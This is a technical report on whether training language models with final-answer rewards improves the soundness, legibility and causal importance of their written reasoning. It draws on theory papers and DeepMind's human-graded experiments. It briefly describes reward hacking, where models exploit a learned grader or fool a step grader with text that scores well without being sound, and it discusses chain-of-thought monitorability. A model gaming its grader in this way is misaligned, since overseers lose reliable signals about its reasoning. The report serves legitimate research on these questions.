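# How Training on Final-Answer Rewards Affects the Quality of Language Models' Written Reasoning

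## What is rewarded, and what makes a reasoning step good

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between reading a problem and giving its final answer. On a maths problem, it usually looks like rough working, with sums, false starts and a check or two. In 2022, researchers noticed that models got simple logic and maths problems right more often when the prompt asked for this working. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to produce it unprompted, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

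That training relies mostly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the quality of a reasoning step doesn't directly affect it. As Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, the reasoning traces are therefore optimised largely for answer correctness.

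Researchers disagree about what the resulting text is. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages traces that reflect what happens inside the model, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the text "mumblings". Some of the disagreement is real, but some comes from using "reasoning" for several different properties of a trace.

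The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier methods used a learned model to score each response. RLVR replaces that model with a short program that extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and returns a fixed reward for a match (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and 0 otherwise. The text before the answer does not affect the reward.

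DeepSeek-AI (2025) used almost the same reward at a larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its model R1-Zero had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to using the tags, regardless of what they contained. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

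The DeepSeek team deliberately left the reasoning steps out of the reward. They had found that models learn to exploit a learned grader by producing text that scores well without being good, and that retraining the grader takes substantial resources. They also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Checking final answers against an answer key avoids these problems and doesn't require anyone to label individual steps.

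### One training update, worked through

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a popular algorithm for turning such rewards into changes in the model. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it, at first with scores from a learned reward model. For each problem the model produces a group of rollouts, meaning complete attempts, each with its own trace and answer. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The algorithm then compares each rollout's reward r with the rewards of its group:

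A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The number A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

If two rollouts in a group of eight reach the correct answer, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation, dividing by eight, of about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by seven gives +1.62 and −0.54, which makes no substantive difference.) If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65; if seven had been, each would have received +0.38. Training therefore reinforces correct rollouts most strongly when they are rare, regardless of how the model reached the answer. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards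 are identical and comparing them provides no information, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, filters out such groups.

GRPO then gives that single number to every token of the rollout, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts contains a false line that a later mistake cancels out. The false line gets +1.73, the same as the true lines around it. A flawless opening in one of the six failed rollouts gets −0.58. Neither case is rare. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, judged nearly a fifth of the steps in a sample of correctly answered solutions to be wrong. Over thousands of updates, however, a bad step that usually leads to a wrong answer will appear mostly in failed rollouts, which make it less likely.

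The alternative is a step reward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a second model scores every step, and the algorithm normalises those scores across the whole group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Steps in the same rollout can therefore get different advantages, whereas an outcome reward under plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same one. However, a step reward of this kind requires a learned grader, with the weaknesses that discouraged the DeepSeek team from using one.

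### Five properties of a trace

Suppose training does change the steps. "Better reasoning" could then mean at least five things:

- **Validity:** each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- **Coherence:** the trace has no detectable local errors or contradictions.
- **Sufficiency:** the trace alone contains enough for another reader to recover the answer.
- **Causal importance:** the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote.
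- **Legibility:** a person or another model can easily read and follow the trace.

A small problem shows how they differ. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8. How many does she have left? A good trace is "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28." The five altered traces below all end with the answer 28.

| Altered trace | What it lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 8 = 20. 20 + 8 = 28. | Validity | Every sum is right, and no line contradicts another |
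| 3 × 12 = 38. 38 − 8 = 28. | Coherence, and so validity | Legibility |
| Count the pens in the boxes, then take away the ones she gave away. | Sufficiency | Validity, legibility |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. (The model answers 28 even with this text deleted.) | Causal importance | Everything else |
| 盒×3→36; weg 8; quedan 28. | Legibility | Validity, and sufficiency for a reader who can decode it |

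All five get the same outcome reward as the good trace. The two with false or unfounded steps are false positives, meaning solutions that reach a correct answer by unsound steps.

Validity is the hardest of the five to establish. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) judged that formally checking steps in word problems is not tractable at scale, so they measured coherence instead. Coherence is necessary for validity but not sufficient. How much the two differ depends on which errors the checker can catch. Their list of errors covers false premises and false rules as well as bad arithmetic, so a careful checker using it should flag the trace that adds the 8 pens Maya gave away, but would miss a subtler non sequitur.

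The vocabulary is not settled either, so two papers that report "coherence" may have measured different things. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), uses the word in a different sense, to mean that earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. In this sense, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step produced the 42, but it can still be valid if the 42 follows from the problem.

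Unlike the other properties, causal importance can't be judged from the text alone. In the pens example, the trace that lacks it is word for word the same as the good one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for it by cutting the trace short at successive points, forcing the model to answer, and measuring how much the probability of its final answer changes. To test sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. A trace can pass this test while still missing steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Yu and colleagues note that a model might write detailed, checkable steps that don't affect its answer, or might depend heavily on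 steps too vague for anyone else to use.

A related word, "faithfulness", usually means that a trace reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. Causal importance is one testable part of faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee soundness, because a model may rely on a wrong step, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring AI Reasoning*.

Roytburg and colleagues found that definitions of legibility are also inconsistent across papers. Some researchers check whether a weak model can catch bad solutions, some whether a human can follow the text, and others whether it contains meaningless strings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates legibility from correctness. On its legibility scale of 0 to 4, a confused trace that goes down wrong paths can still get full marks if a person can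 follow it. The paper scores "coverage", which is close to sufficiency, on a separate scale, where a trace in a foreign language can get full marks if all the necessary steps are present.

### Better than what?

Whether outcome rewards improve the reasoning steps also depends on what the trained model is compared with. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 of a model's 100 traces are sound before training, 55 are sound after training with outcome rewards, and 70 would have been sound after training with step rewards instead. Outcome rewards then produced 15 more sound traces than before training but 15 fewer than step rewards would have, and 45 traces are still unsound. Three papers could each report one of these findings and seem to contradict one another.

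Comparing a trained model with its own starting point shows what the training changed, but this requires access to both versions and to their raw traces. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine, so outside researchers mostly use open models, often small ones. Samineni and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion. Results from models of that size may not apply to the strongest current systems.

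Comparing a model trained on final-answer rewards with one trained on step rewards shows developers what they lose by leaving the steps out of the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares outcome-only, step-only and combined rewards for the same small model on the same grade-school maths problems. Such experiments are rarer because someone has to supply the step rewards.

Comparing a trace with an ideal of sound reasoning is the harshest comparison, and the one that matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark on which the share of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. This figure measures how far traces fall short of the ideal, but not whether training on final answers widened or narrowed the gap.

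The choice of which traces to count can also affect the result. Emmons and colleagues grade only traces that end in a correct answer, because a model writes confused text when a problem is too hard for it, and the score would then partly measure ability. This is sensible for their purpose, but in a before-and-after study it means the two sets of traces come from different problems, since a trained model solves more problems, including harder ones. Counting every trace avoids this but makes the score partly a measure of ability again. Accuracy can't replace either way of grading traces, because it can rise without them getting better. In *Beyond Semantics*, a study from Kambhampati's group, GRPO training made solutions more accurate without making the traces more valid.

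### Judge models

For some tasks, a program can grade the reasoning steps exactly, by redoing the arithmetic or checking a formal proof, and Nwadike and colleagues recommend this wherever possible. But most traces are free-form prose, which people can grade only slowly, and there can be a lot to grade. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces, and their wordiest model averaged 5,716 tokens per trace. So most studies use a judge model, a language model that receives the trace and written grading instructions. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three common set-ups, in which the judge rules on the whole trace, finds the first wrong step, or assesses one step given the problem and the steps before it.

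The reliability of the judges varies a great deal between studies. Samineni and colleagues tested theirs, GPT-4o, on responses that people had labelled, 25 for each of four error types and 100 with no error. It classified 57.8% correctly, while a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. Part of the shortfall came from formatting errors, which have little to do with reasoning, but the margin is still small for a paper whose main result rests on the judge. A judge's instructions also include decisions about what counts as an error. In one worked example from Samineni and colleagues' prompt, a solution goes straight from a total of 54,000 dollars for 3,600 acorns to a price of 15 dollars each. The prompt marks the unwritten division as a false rule, though many teachers would accept the omission.

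Emmons and colleagues validated their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, more thoroughly. They deliberately damaged good traces by encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or deleting an important step, and confirmed that the judge's scores fell. They warn that the judge might miss other kinds of damage that arise naturally in training. Yu and colleagues found that their sufficiency scores hardly changed when they swapped one strong second model for another, though strong models could still make the same errors.

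Nwadike and colleagues would treat rubric-based judging as a fallback and give it less weight as evidence, which seems right. An unreliable judge distorts a before-and-after comparison less if it makes the same mistakes on both sets of traces. But training may also change the style of the writing along with its substance. If the trained model writes tidier, more confident solutions, a judge may miss errors it would have caught in the untidy ones, and the steps will appear to have improved when only the presentation has.

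## Theory: when rewarding answers also favours sound steps

Rewarding only the final answer can still improve the steps, if sound steps lead to correct answers more often than unsound steps do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea as a theorem about GRPO that is short enough to check by hand.

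### The theorem

Take a single problem and a model that attempts it many times. The theorem uses three numbers:

- p is the share of rollouts with a sound trace, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete.
- a is the chance that a rollout with a sound trace ends in the correct answer.
- b is the chance that a rollout with an unsound trace does.

The theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that a is greater than b. Wen and colleagues call this "logical coherence" and justify it by arguing that models pick up strong logical habits in pretraining. The second is that the group of rollouts is large enough for its average and spread to be stable, and contains both successes and failures.

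The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is

m = pa + (1 − p)b

and its standard deviation s is the square root of m(1 − m). A sound trace earns a on average, so its expected advantage is (a − m)/s. An unsound trace earns b on average, which gives (b − m)/s. Substituting for m:

expected advantage of a sound trace = (1 − p)(a − b)/s

expected advantage of an unsound trace = −p(a − b)/s

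If a is greater than b, sound traces have a positive expected advantage and unsound ones a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound traces more likely and that p rises steadily during training.

Suppose that 30% of a model's traces are sound, that sound traces give the correct answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Sound traces get an expected advantage of about +1.00 and unsound ones about −0.43. Splitting the rollouts by both steps and answer gives a less comfortable picture:

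| Steps | Answer | Share of rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 27% | +1.20 |
| Unsound | Correct | 14% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

About one rollout in seven reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning and receives the same advantage as a flawless solution. Unsound traces receive a lower average advantage than sound ones only because most of them reach a wrong answer.

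The proof still holds if "sound" is replaced with any other property that correct rollouts have more often than wrong ones. Wen and colleagues themselves substitute "long" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training. By the same reasoning, if a model solves a problem equally often in clean English and in cryptic fragments, a equals b and the reward favours neither style. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to expect valid reasoning than legible reasoning.

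### When unsound traces do better

How likely the condition is to hold depends on how "sound" is defined. If a sound trace is one with no invalid or missing steps, its final answer can be marked wrong only because of a copying mistake or a faulty answer key. Under this strict definition, a is close to 1 and the condition holds almost automatically. The condition is less certain to hold if a sound trace is one in which the model tries to derive the answer by a legitimate method, because the model has many chances to make a mistake in a long derivation.

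Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to many problems from its pretraining data. When it tries to derive an answer properly it slips half the time, so a is 0.5. When it recalls an answer and writes some plausible filler in front of it, it is right 60% of the time, so b is 0.6. With p still at 0.3, the proper derivations get an expected advantage of about −0.14 and the recalled answers about +0.06. Training would then push the model, gently, away from deriving anything. (Whether real models behave like this is a matter for the evidence on shortcut steps.)

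Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence may not always hold. A base model's biases can lead incorrect traces to correct answers, and training could then reinforce those traces. They think fixing this may require other methods, such as learning from human feedback. They also say the theory covers only the problems in the training set, so it doesn't guarantee sound steps on new ones.

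### Equal rewards for unequal steps

The theorem compares all sound traces with all unsound ones. For someone who checks only the answer and then relies on the steps, the relevant comparison is between sound and unsound traces that both end in the correct answer. Among these traces, the reward does not favour the sound ones. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the training signal depends on whether a rollout is correct, not on how the model divides its probability among the correct rollouts.

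Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many models tie for the best possible score if only the reward counts. On a given problem, a model that always writes the same sound proof gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that always writes the same flawed proof that happens to reach the right answer.

Many training runs break this tie by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β, the temperature, times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best possible model under this objective has an exact formula:

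new probability of a rollout = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman's proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution, so the objective is highest when the two are identical. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that when two rollouts have equal rewards, their relative probability doesn't change from its starting value, whatever the value of β, because the exponential factor is the same for both.

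Both papers are about the diversity of a model's outputs, and applying the formula to sound and unsound traces is this report's own derivation. In the first example above, 27% of rollouts were sound and correct and 14% were unsound and correct. The optimum multiplies both figures by the same factor, so 66% of correct answers (0.27/0.41) come from sound traces both before and after training.

| Temperature β | Correct answers | Sound traces, among all rollouts | Sound traces, among correct answers | b, the success rate of unsound traces |
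|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 30% | 66% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 66% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 56% | 66% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 65% | 66% | 97% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 66% | 66% | 100% |

Sound traces more than double as a share of all rollouts, in the direction that Wen and colleagues predict, but the whole gain comes from removing wrong answers. A third of the correct solutions are still unsound, no matter how long the training or how low the temperature. In the example with memorised answers, the same formula gives a fall in the sound share of all rollouts from 30% to 26%. In general, the share rises if a is greater than b and falls if a is smaller. The theorem therefore gets the direction right, and the formula adds an upper limit on the share.

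The last column of the table shows why p stops rising. Wen and colleagues expect a to increase and b to decrease during training, which would widen the gap between them. In the exact optimum, b rises instead, because training removes unsound traces that fail and keeps those that reach the correct answer. As the gap closes, sound traces lose their advantage.

For the sound share among correct answers to rise, training has to do something the formula leaves out, and the obvious candidate is generalisation. The formula treats every trace as separately adjustable, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so reinforcing one careful derivation may make others more likely too. The theorem implicitly assumes such generalisation. If a and b stay fixed while p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the sound share among correct answers rises from 66% to 87%, but a and b can stay fixed only if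 sound traces become more likely as a class, including some that end in wrong answers. This is plausible for a large model, but a proof about average advantages can't establish it. Generalisation could also lower the sound share, if rewarding lucky guesses makes the model guess more often.

The share can also drift because training never reaches the exact optimum. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse plain gradient ascent on the average reward, using an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. They find that when two outcomes earn the same reward, the gap between their probabilities widens in favour of the likelier one, because the size of each update is proportional to the outcome's current probability. If the outcomes are whole traces, a sound derivation that starts at 20% increases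 its lead over a lucky guess that starts at 10%, but the guess would benefit if the starting probabilities were reversed. Any single long trace has a tiny probability, so in a language model this effect would have to act on families of similar traces.

According to Dymetman, training may also miss the optimum because a real network cannot represent it. A low temperature then pushes the model towards a few correct outputs that it can represent easily. In a toy experiment with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, a restricted model ended up putting more than 99% of its probability on the sequence 0, 0, 0, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. For a maths problem, the easiest correct output might be a standard derivation or a memorised answer with filler in front of it.

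Even a small reward for sound steps could break the tie between correct solutions and decide which ones survive. At a temperature of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the relative probability of two rollouts by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The step reward would favour sound reasoning if the grader is reliable, but if the model can fool the grader, training could favour flawed reasoning instead.

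### Credit for individual steps

So far we have treated each trace as either sound or unsound as a whole. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses what happens to each step, using a model simple enough for exact results.

Their model writes a trace of fixed length. At every step it picks one operation from a fixed list, and the operation determines the next token from the text so far. In long addition, for instance, one operation might add the next pair of digits. The model can already perform every operation, and training changes only how often it picks each one at each step. One sequence of operations, the right method, always produces the correct answer, and other sequences may sometimes produce it. A verifier checks the final output, and the model trains only on rollouts that pass, with no KL penalty.

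The central quantity is what Barzilai and colleagues call the task-advantage ratio (unrelated to GRPO's advantage). For a given operation at a given step, it is

ρ = chance of success if the model picks the operation / chance of success if it picks another

Let q be the chance that the model picks the operation, and q₊ the chance that it did so in a rollout that went on to succeed. The expected change in the operation's score is then proportional to

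q₊ × (1 − q) × (1 − 1/ρ)

which simplifies to q₊ − q. In words, training reinforces a choice to the extent that successful rollouts contain it more often than rollouts in general. Suppose the model picks the right operation 40% of the time, and succeeds in 60% of rollouts when it does and 30% when it doesn't. The ratio is 2, successful rollouts contain the right operation 57% of the time, and the signal is +0.17. A ratio below 1 would make the signal negative. This is the condition of Wen and colleagues again, a greater than b, but for a single choice.

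Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right method if, at every step, the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed positive margin α, and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. Both conditions must hold for the starting model and for every model at least as likely as the starting one to pick the right operation at each step. The number of updates needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of reasoning steps and with 1 + 1/α, and it is larger when the starting model rarely picks some of the right operations. Under these conditions, training brings the chance of picking the right operation close to 1 at every step, so the model learns the steps and not merely the answers.

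Whether the margin exists depends partly on the problem. In one version of the setting, each wrong step leaves the model some chance λ of recovering and still passing the verifier, and the chances for different wrong steps multiply. The ratio for the right operation is then 1/λ, so the last factor in the signal is 1 − λ. This factor is 0.5 for an error that the model recovers from half the time and 0.01 for one that it recovers from 99 times in 100. Training on answers therefore quickly removes errors that often lead to a wrong answer, but it removes nearly harmless errors very slowly and doesn't correct errors that never affect the answer. This is a serious gap for a reader who cares about validity, because reasoning that reaches the right answer can still contain false steps.

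Parity problems are at the other extreme. The model reads a string of d bits and has to multiply together a hidden subset of them, deciding at each bit whether to include it. Any wrong subset still gives the correct answer half the time. A right decision about one bit helps only if all the other decisions are right too, so for a model that starts by choosing at random the margin is 1/2^(d−1). With 10 bits, the right decision at one step raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.1%. With 30 bits, the margin is below one in 500 million. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, because a language model's chance of reaching the correct answer usually rises after a correct step and falls after a mistake.

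The base model also matters, as a two-step example shows. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and at each step the model writes 1 or 2. Writing "1, 1" always passes, writing "2, 2" passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed outputs always fail. If the model initially writes 1 with probability p₀ at each step, then picking 1, the right choice, at either step succeeds with probability p₀, because the other step has to match it. Picking 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p₀/(1 − p₀), which is greater than 1 only if p₀ is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, a model that starts above 1/3 reaches 100% success, while one that starts below it ends up writing only "2, 2" and stays at 50%.

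With a starting value of p₀ = 0.2, training raises the model's pass rate from 36% to 50%, but the share of rollouts that use the right method falls from 4% to zero.

This outcome also shows that the positive expected advantage in the theorem of Wen and colleagues does not guarantee that sound traces become more common when traces share parameters. The theorem's condition holds here by a wide margin, since the right method always succeeds (a = 1) and b is only 1/3 at the start. But the model adjusts each step separately and can't reinforce "1, 1" as a unit. At p₀ = 0.2, most rollouts that begin with 1 continue with 2 and fail, so training discourages an opening 1. Using GRPO's advantages in the calculation lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/4, so a start of 0.2 still fails.

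### Why easy problems may matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for a different task. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains, along with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this in a single step for chains of every length, so it has to write down intermediate points. It gets the same reward whether it follows the chain directly to the end or moves back and forth any number of times before reaching it.

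A simple one-layer transformer trained only on the final answer provably learns to walk straight along a chain, provided that it starts with a slight preference for moving forward and that enough training problems start near the end of a chain. The proof suggests that this happens because jumping to a distant point, rather than a neighbour, makes the model equally likely to finish on either chain, and walking straight avoids such jumps. A reward that ignores the steps can therefore still favour the cleanest of several successful methods.

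The result reverses without easy problems. If every starting point is far from the end of the chain, the model hardly changes even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length. An untrained model on a long chain will almost certainly jump somewhere along the way, so its answer is close to a coin toss regardless of what it does at any one step. This difficulty resembles the one with parity, but here the trainer can remove it by choosing different problems.

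Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary three-billion-parameter language model, using systems of arithmetic equations and a reward for the final answer and its format. After training only on the hardest problems, the model scored 52.9% on new problems of that difficulty, compared with 96.2% after training on an even mixture of easy and hard problems. They also had a language model examine 100 correct solutions to a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant equations form a single chain. It judged that 98 of them traced the chain back and then computed the values forward in order. That figure is for the trained model only, so it doesn't show how much training improved the order of the steps. The task also leaves little room for lucky guesses, unlike many benchmark problems with short answers.

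### What an experiment could check

The most informative measure is the share of correct answers reached through sound steps, compared on each problem before and after training. If training only reweights traces that the model could already write, that share should stay the same on each problem. If it rises, the model has probably generalised in favour of sound steps. Wen and colleagues define this measure for each problem and report that its average rose during a training run, though this result should be weighed alongside other before-and-after comparisons.

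If all correct solutions are pooled, the share with sound steps can fall just because a more accurate model solves more hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 80% of attempts, and 90% of those correct solutions have sound steps. It solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, and 30% of those correct solutions have sound steps. With equal numbers of attempts at each problem, 83% of all its correct solutions have sound steps. If training makes the model solve both problems every time without changing the share for either one, the pooled share falls to 60%. Averaging the shares for individual problems over a fixed set that the model can solve both before and after training avoids this.

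The success rate of unsound traces, b, distinguishes the two accounts more clearly. Under pure reweighting, b should rise during training, from 20% towards 100% in the example above, but Wen and colleagues expect it to fall. Measuring it would require grading the steps of wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

The theories also make predictions that researchers could test from the base model alone. They could sample many attempts at each problem, estimate a and b, and predict on which problems sound traces will become less common. For single steps, they could stop a trace at a chosen point, have the model continue many times from a right step and from a wrong one, and compare the success rates. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure or predict their ratio in real language models. If it can be estimated this way, errors from which the base model usually recovers should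 persist longer in training than errors that usually lead to a wrong answer.

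## The first controlled experiments, graded by people

In 2022, two years before *Tulu 3* gave RLVR its name, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often a model's correct answers rest on faulty steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions. They then had people grade the model's steps.

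Their main measure is the trace error rate, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They excluded solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to filter out, whereas a student who sees the right answer has little reason to doubt the steps before it.

One of their examples concerns Sam, who wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, so he falls short by 55. The model miscalculated the total sales as 55 instead of 65 and subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from 120 again, which gave the correct answer, 55.

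### Training on answers or on steps

The training method was expert iteration, which is simpler than GRPO. In each of five rounds, the model attempts each problem 96 times, a filter keeps the good attempts, and the model learns to imitate them. When the feedback is on answers, an attempt counts as good if its final answer is correct, so the bread solution would pass. Expert iteration discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO makes the model less likely to produce them.

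Some runs started with the base model and five worked examples in its prompt ("few-shot"), while others started with a model already trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this imitation as feedback on steps, because the model is trained on every line of each solution.

They also trained two kinds of reward model, each of which reads a solution and predicts "correct" or "incorrect" after every step:

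- An **outcome-supervised reward model** learns from the answer key. Every step of a solution gets the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer was right.
- A **process-supervised reward model** learns from people, who labelled whether the steps so far were right. The team collected 9,856 such labels on 1,560 solutions.

The team can use a reward model to pick one of the 96 attempts at test time (reranking) or to select which attempts the language model is trained to imitate. Without a reward model, the team took a majority vote on the final answer and picked a random solution that reached the winning answer.

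Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test to become graders. They saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. For each of ten set-ups, they graded 200 solutions with correct answers, with two graders per solution. The table shows seven of the ten set-ups. The low end of each range counts only solutions in which both graders found a major mistake, and the high end counts those in which at least one did.

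| Start and training | Chosen by | Answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then RL on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then RL on answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot, then RL on answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot, then RL against the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
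| Imitation, then RL on answers | Outcome-supervised model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then RL against the process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

A model trained on final answers had nearly the same answer error as one trained to imitate human-written steps (23.5% against 22.3%), and it needed only a few tokens of human-written labels per problem rather than hundreds. But its trace error was much higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%. With reranking, the few-shot model trained directly on answers still had a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best step-based method. Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that emulates it.

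However, the models with 12.4% and 3.8% differ in their starting point as well as their reward. Among the models that began with imitation and used reranking, the reward made no visible difference. Trace error was 3.7% after RL on answers, 3.4% after RL against the outcome-supervised model and 3.8% after RL against the process-supervised one. Most of the headline gap therefore seems to come from whether the model had first learned to write solutions from people. (Reranking may also hide differences between the rewards, since it picks one solution out of 96.)

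The experiment provides less evidence on whether training on answers improved or worsened the steps. Uesato and colleagues did not grade the few-shot model before its reinforcement learning, so the 19.8% trace error rate could be a rise or a fall. They remark that they did not reuse this model's solutions from earlier rounds because the early ones contained many trace errors, which hints that the rate fell.

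For the run that started from an imitation-trained model, they graded the model before and after training. Under majority voting, trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change they say is not statistically significant. With reranking, it fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. The share of all problems with a correct answer and no wrong step went from about 69% to 70% under majority voting. This is roughly what pure reweighting would produce, but changes this small could easily be noise.

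### How far the raters disagreed

The ranges in the table are wide. If both raters must find a mistake for a solution to count as faulty, the rates of 12.4% and 3.8% fall to 2.1% and 0.5%, or about four faulty solutions in 200 and one in 200. The few-shot model's improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% disappears, because the stricter count gives 2.1% and 2.6%. The gaps between the few-shot and imitation models have the same direction under either count, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

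Raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, where raters had to locate the first mistake, it was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw behind a correct answer can be subtle. Some of the disagreement was trivial, such as when a rater failed a solution because it had a blank line before the final answer.

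### A grader trained only on answers

The 5.5% result is surprising because its reward model was trained without any step labels, only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Yet on 913 steps that people had labelled, the reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer-based labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step five. The answer-based label is "incorrect" for all six steps, while the human label is "correct" for the first four. A reward model that has read only the first two steps can't detect the later error, so it will probably predict "correct", which matches the human label. This explains some of the gap, but the reward model also agreed more with the human labels at the last step, where the two labels differ only when a correct answer follows faulty steps. In most of those cases,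 it must have predicted "incorrect", as the human label did. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the reward model than working out the answer internally.

If so, a learned grader can favour sound reasoning over unsound reasoning when both reach the correct answer, even when all its labels come from an answer key, whereas a program that only compares final answers, as in RLVR, cannot. But Uesato and colleagues warn that the learned grader's advantage may be specific to maths problems, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

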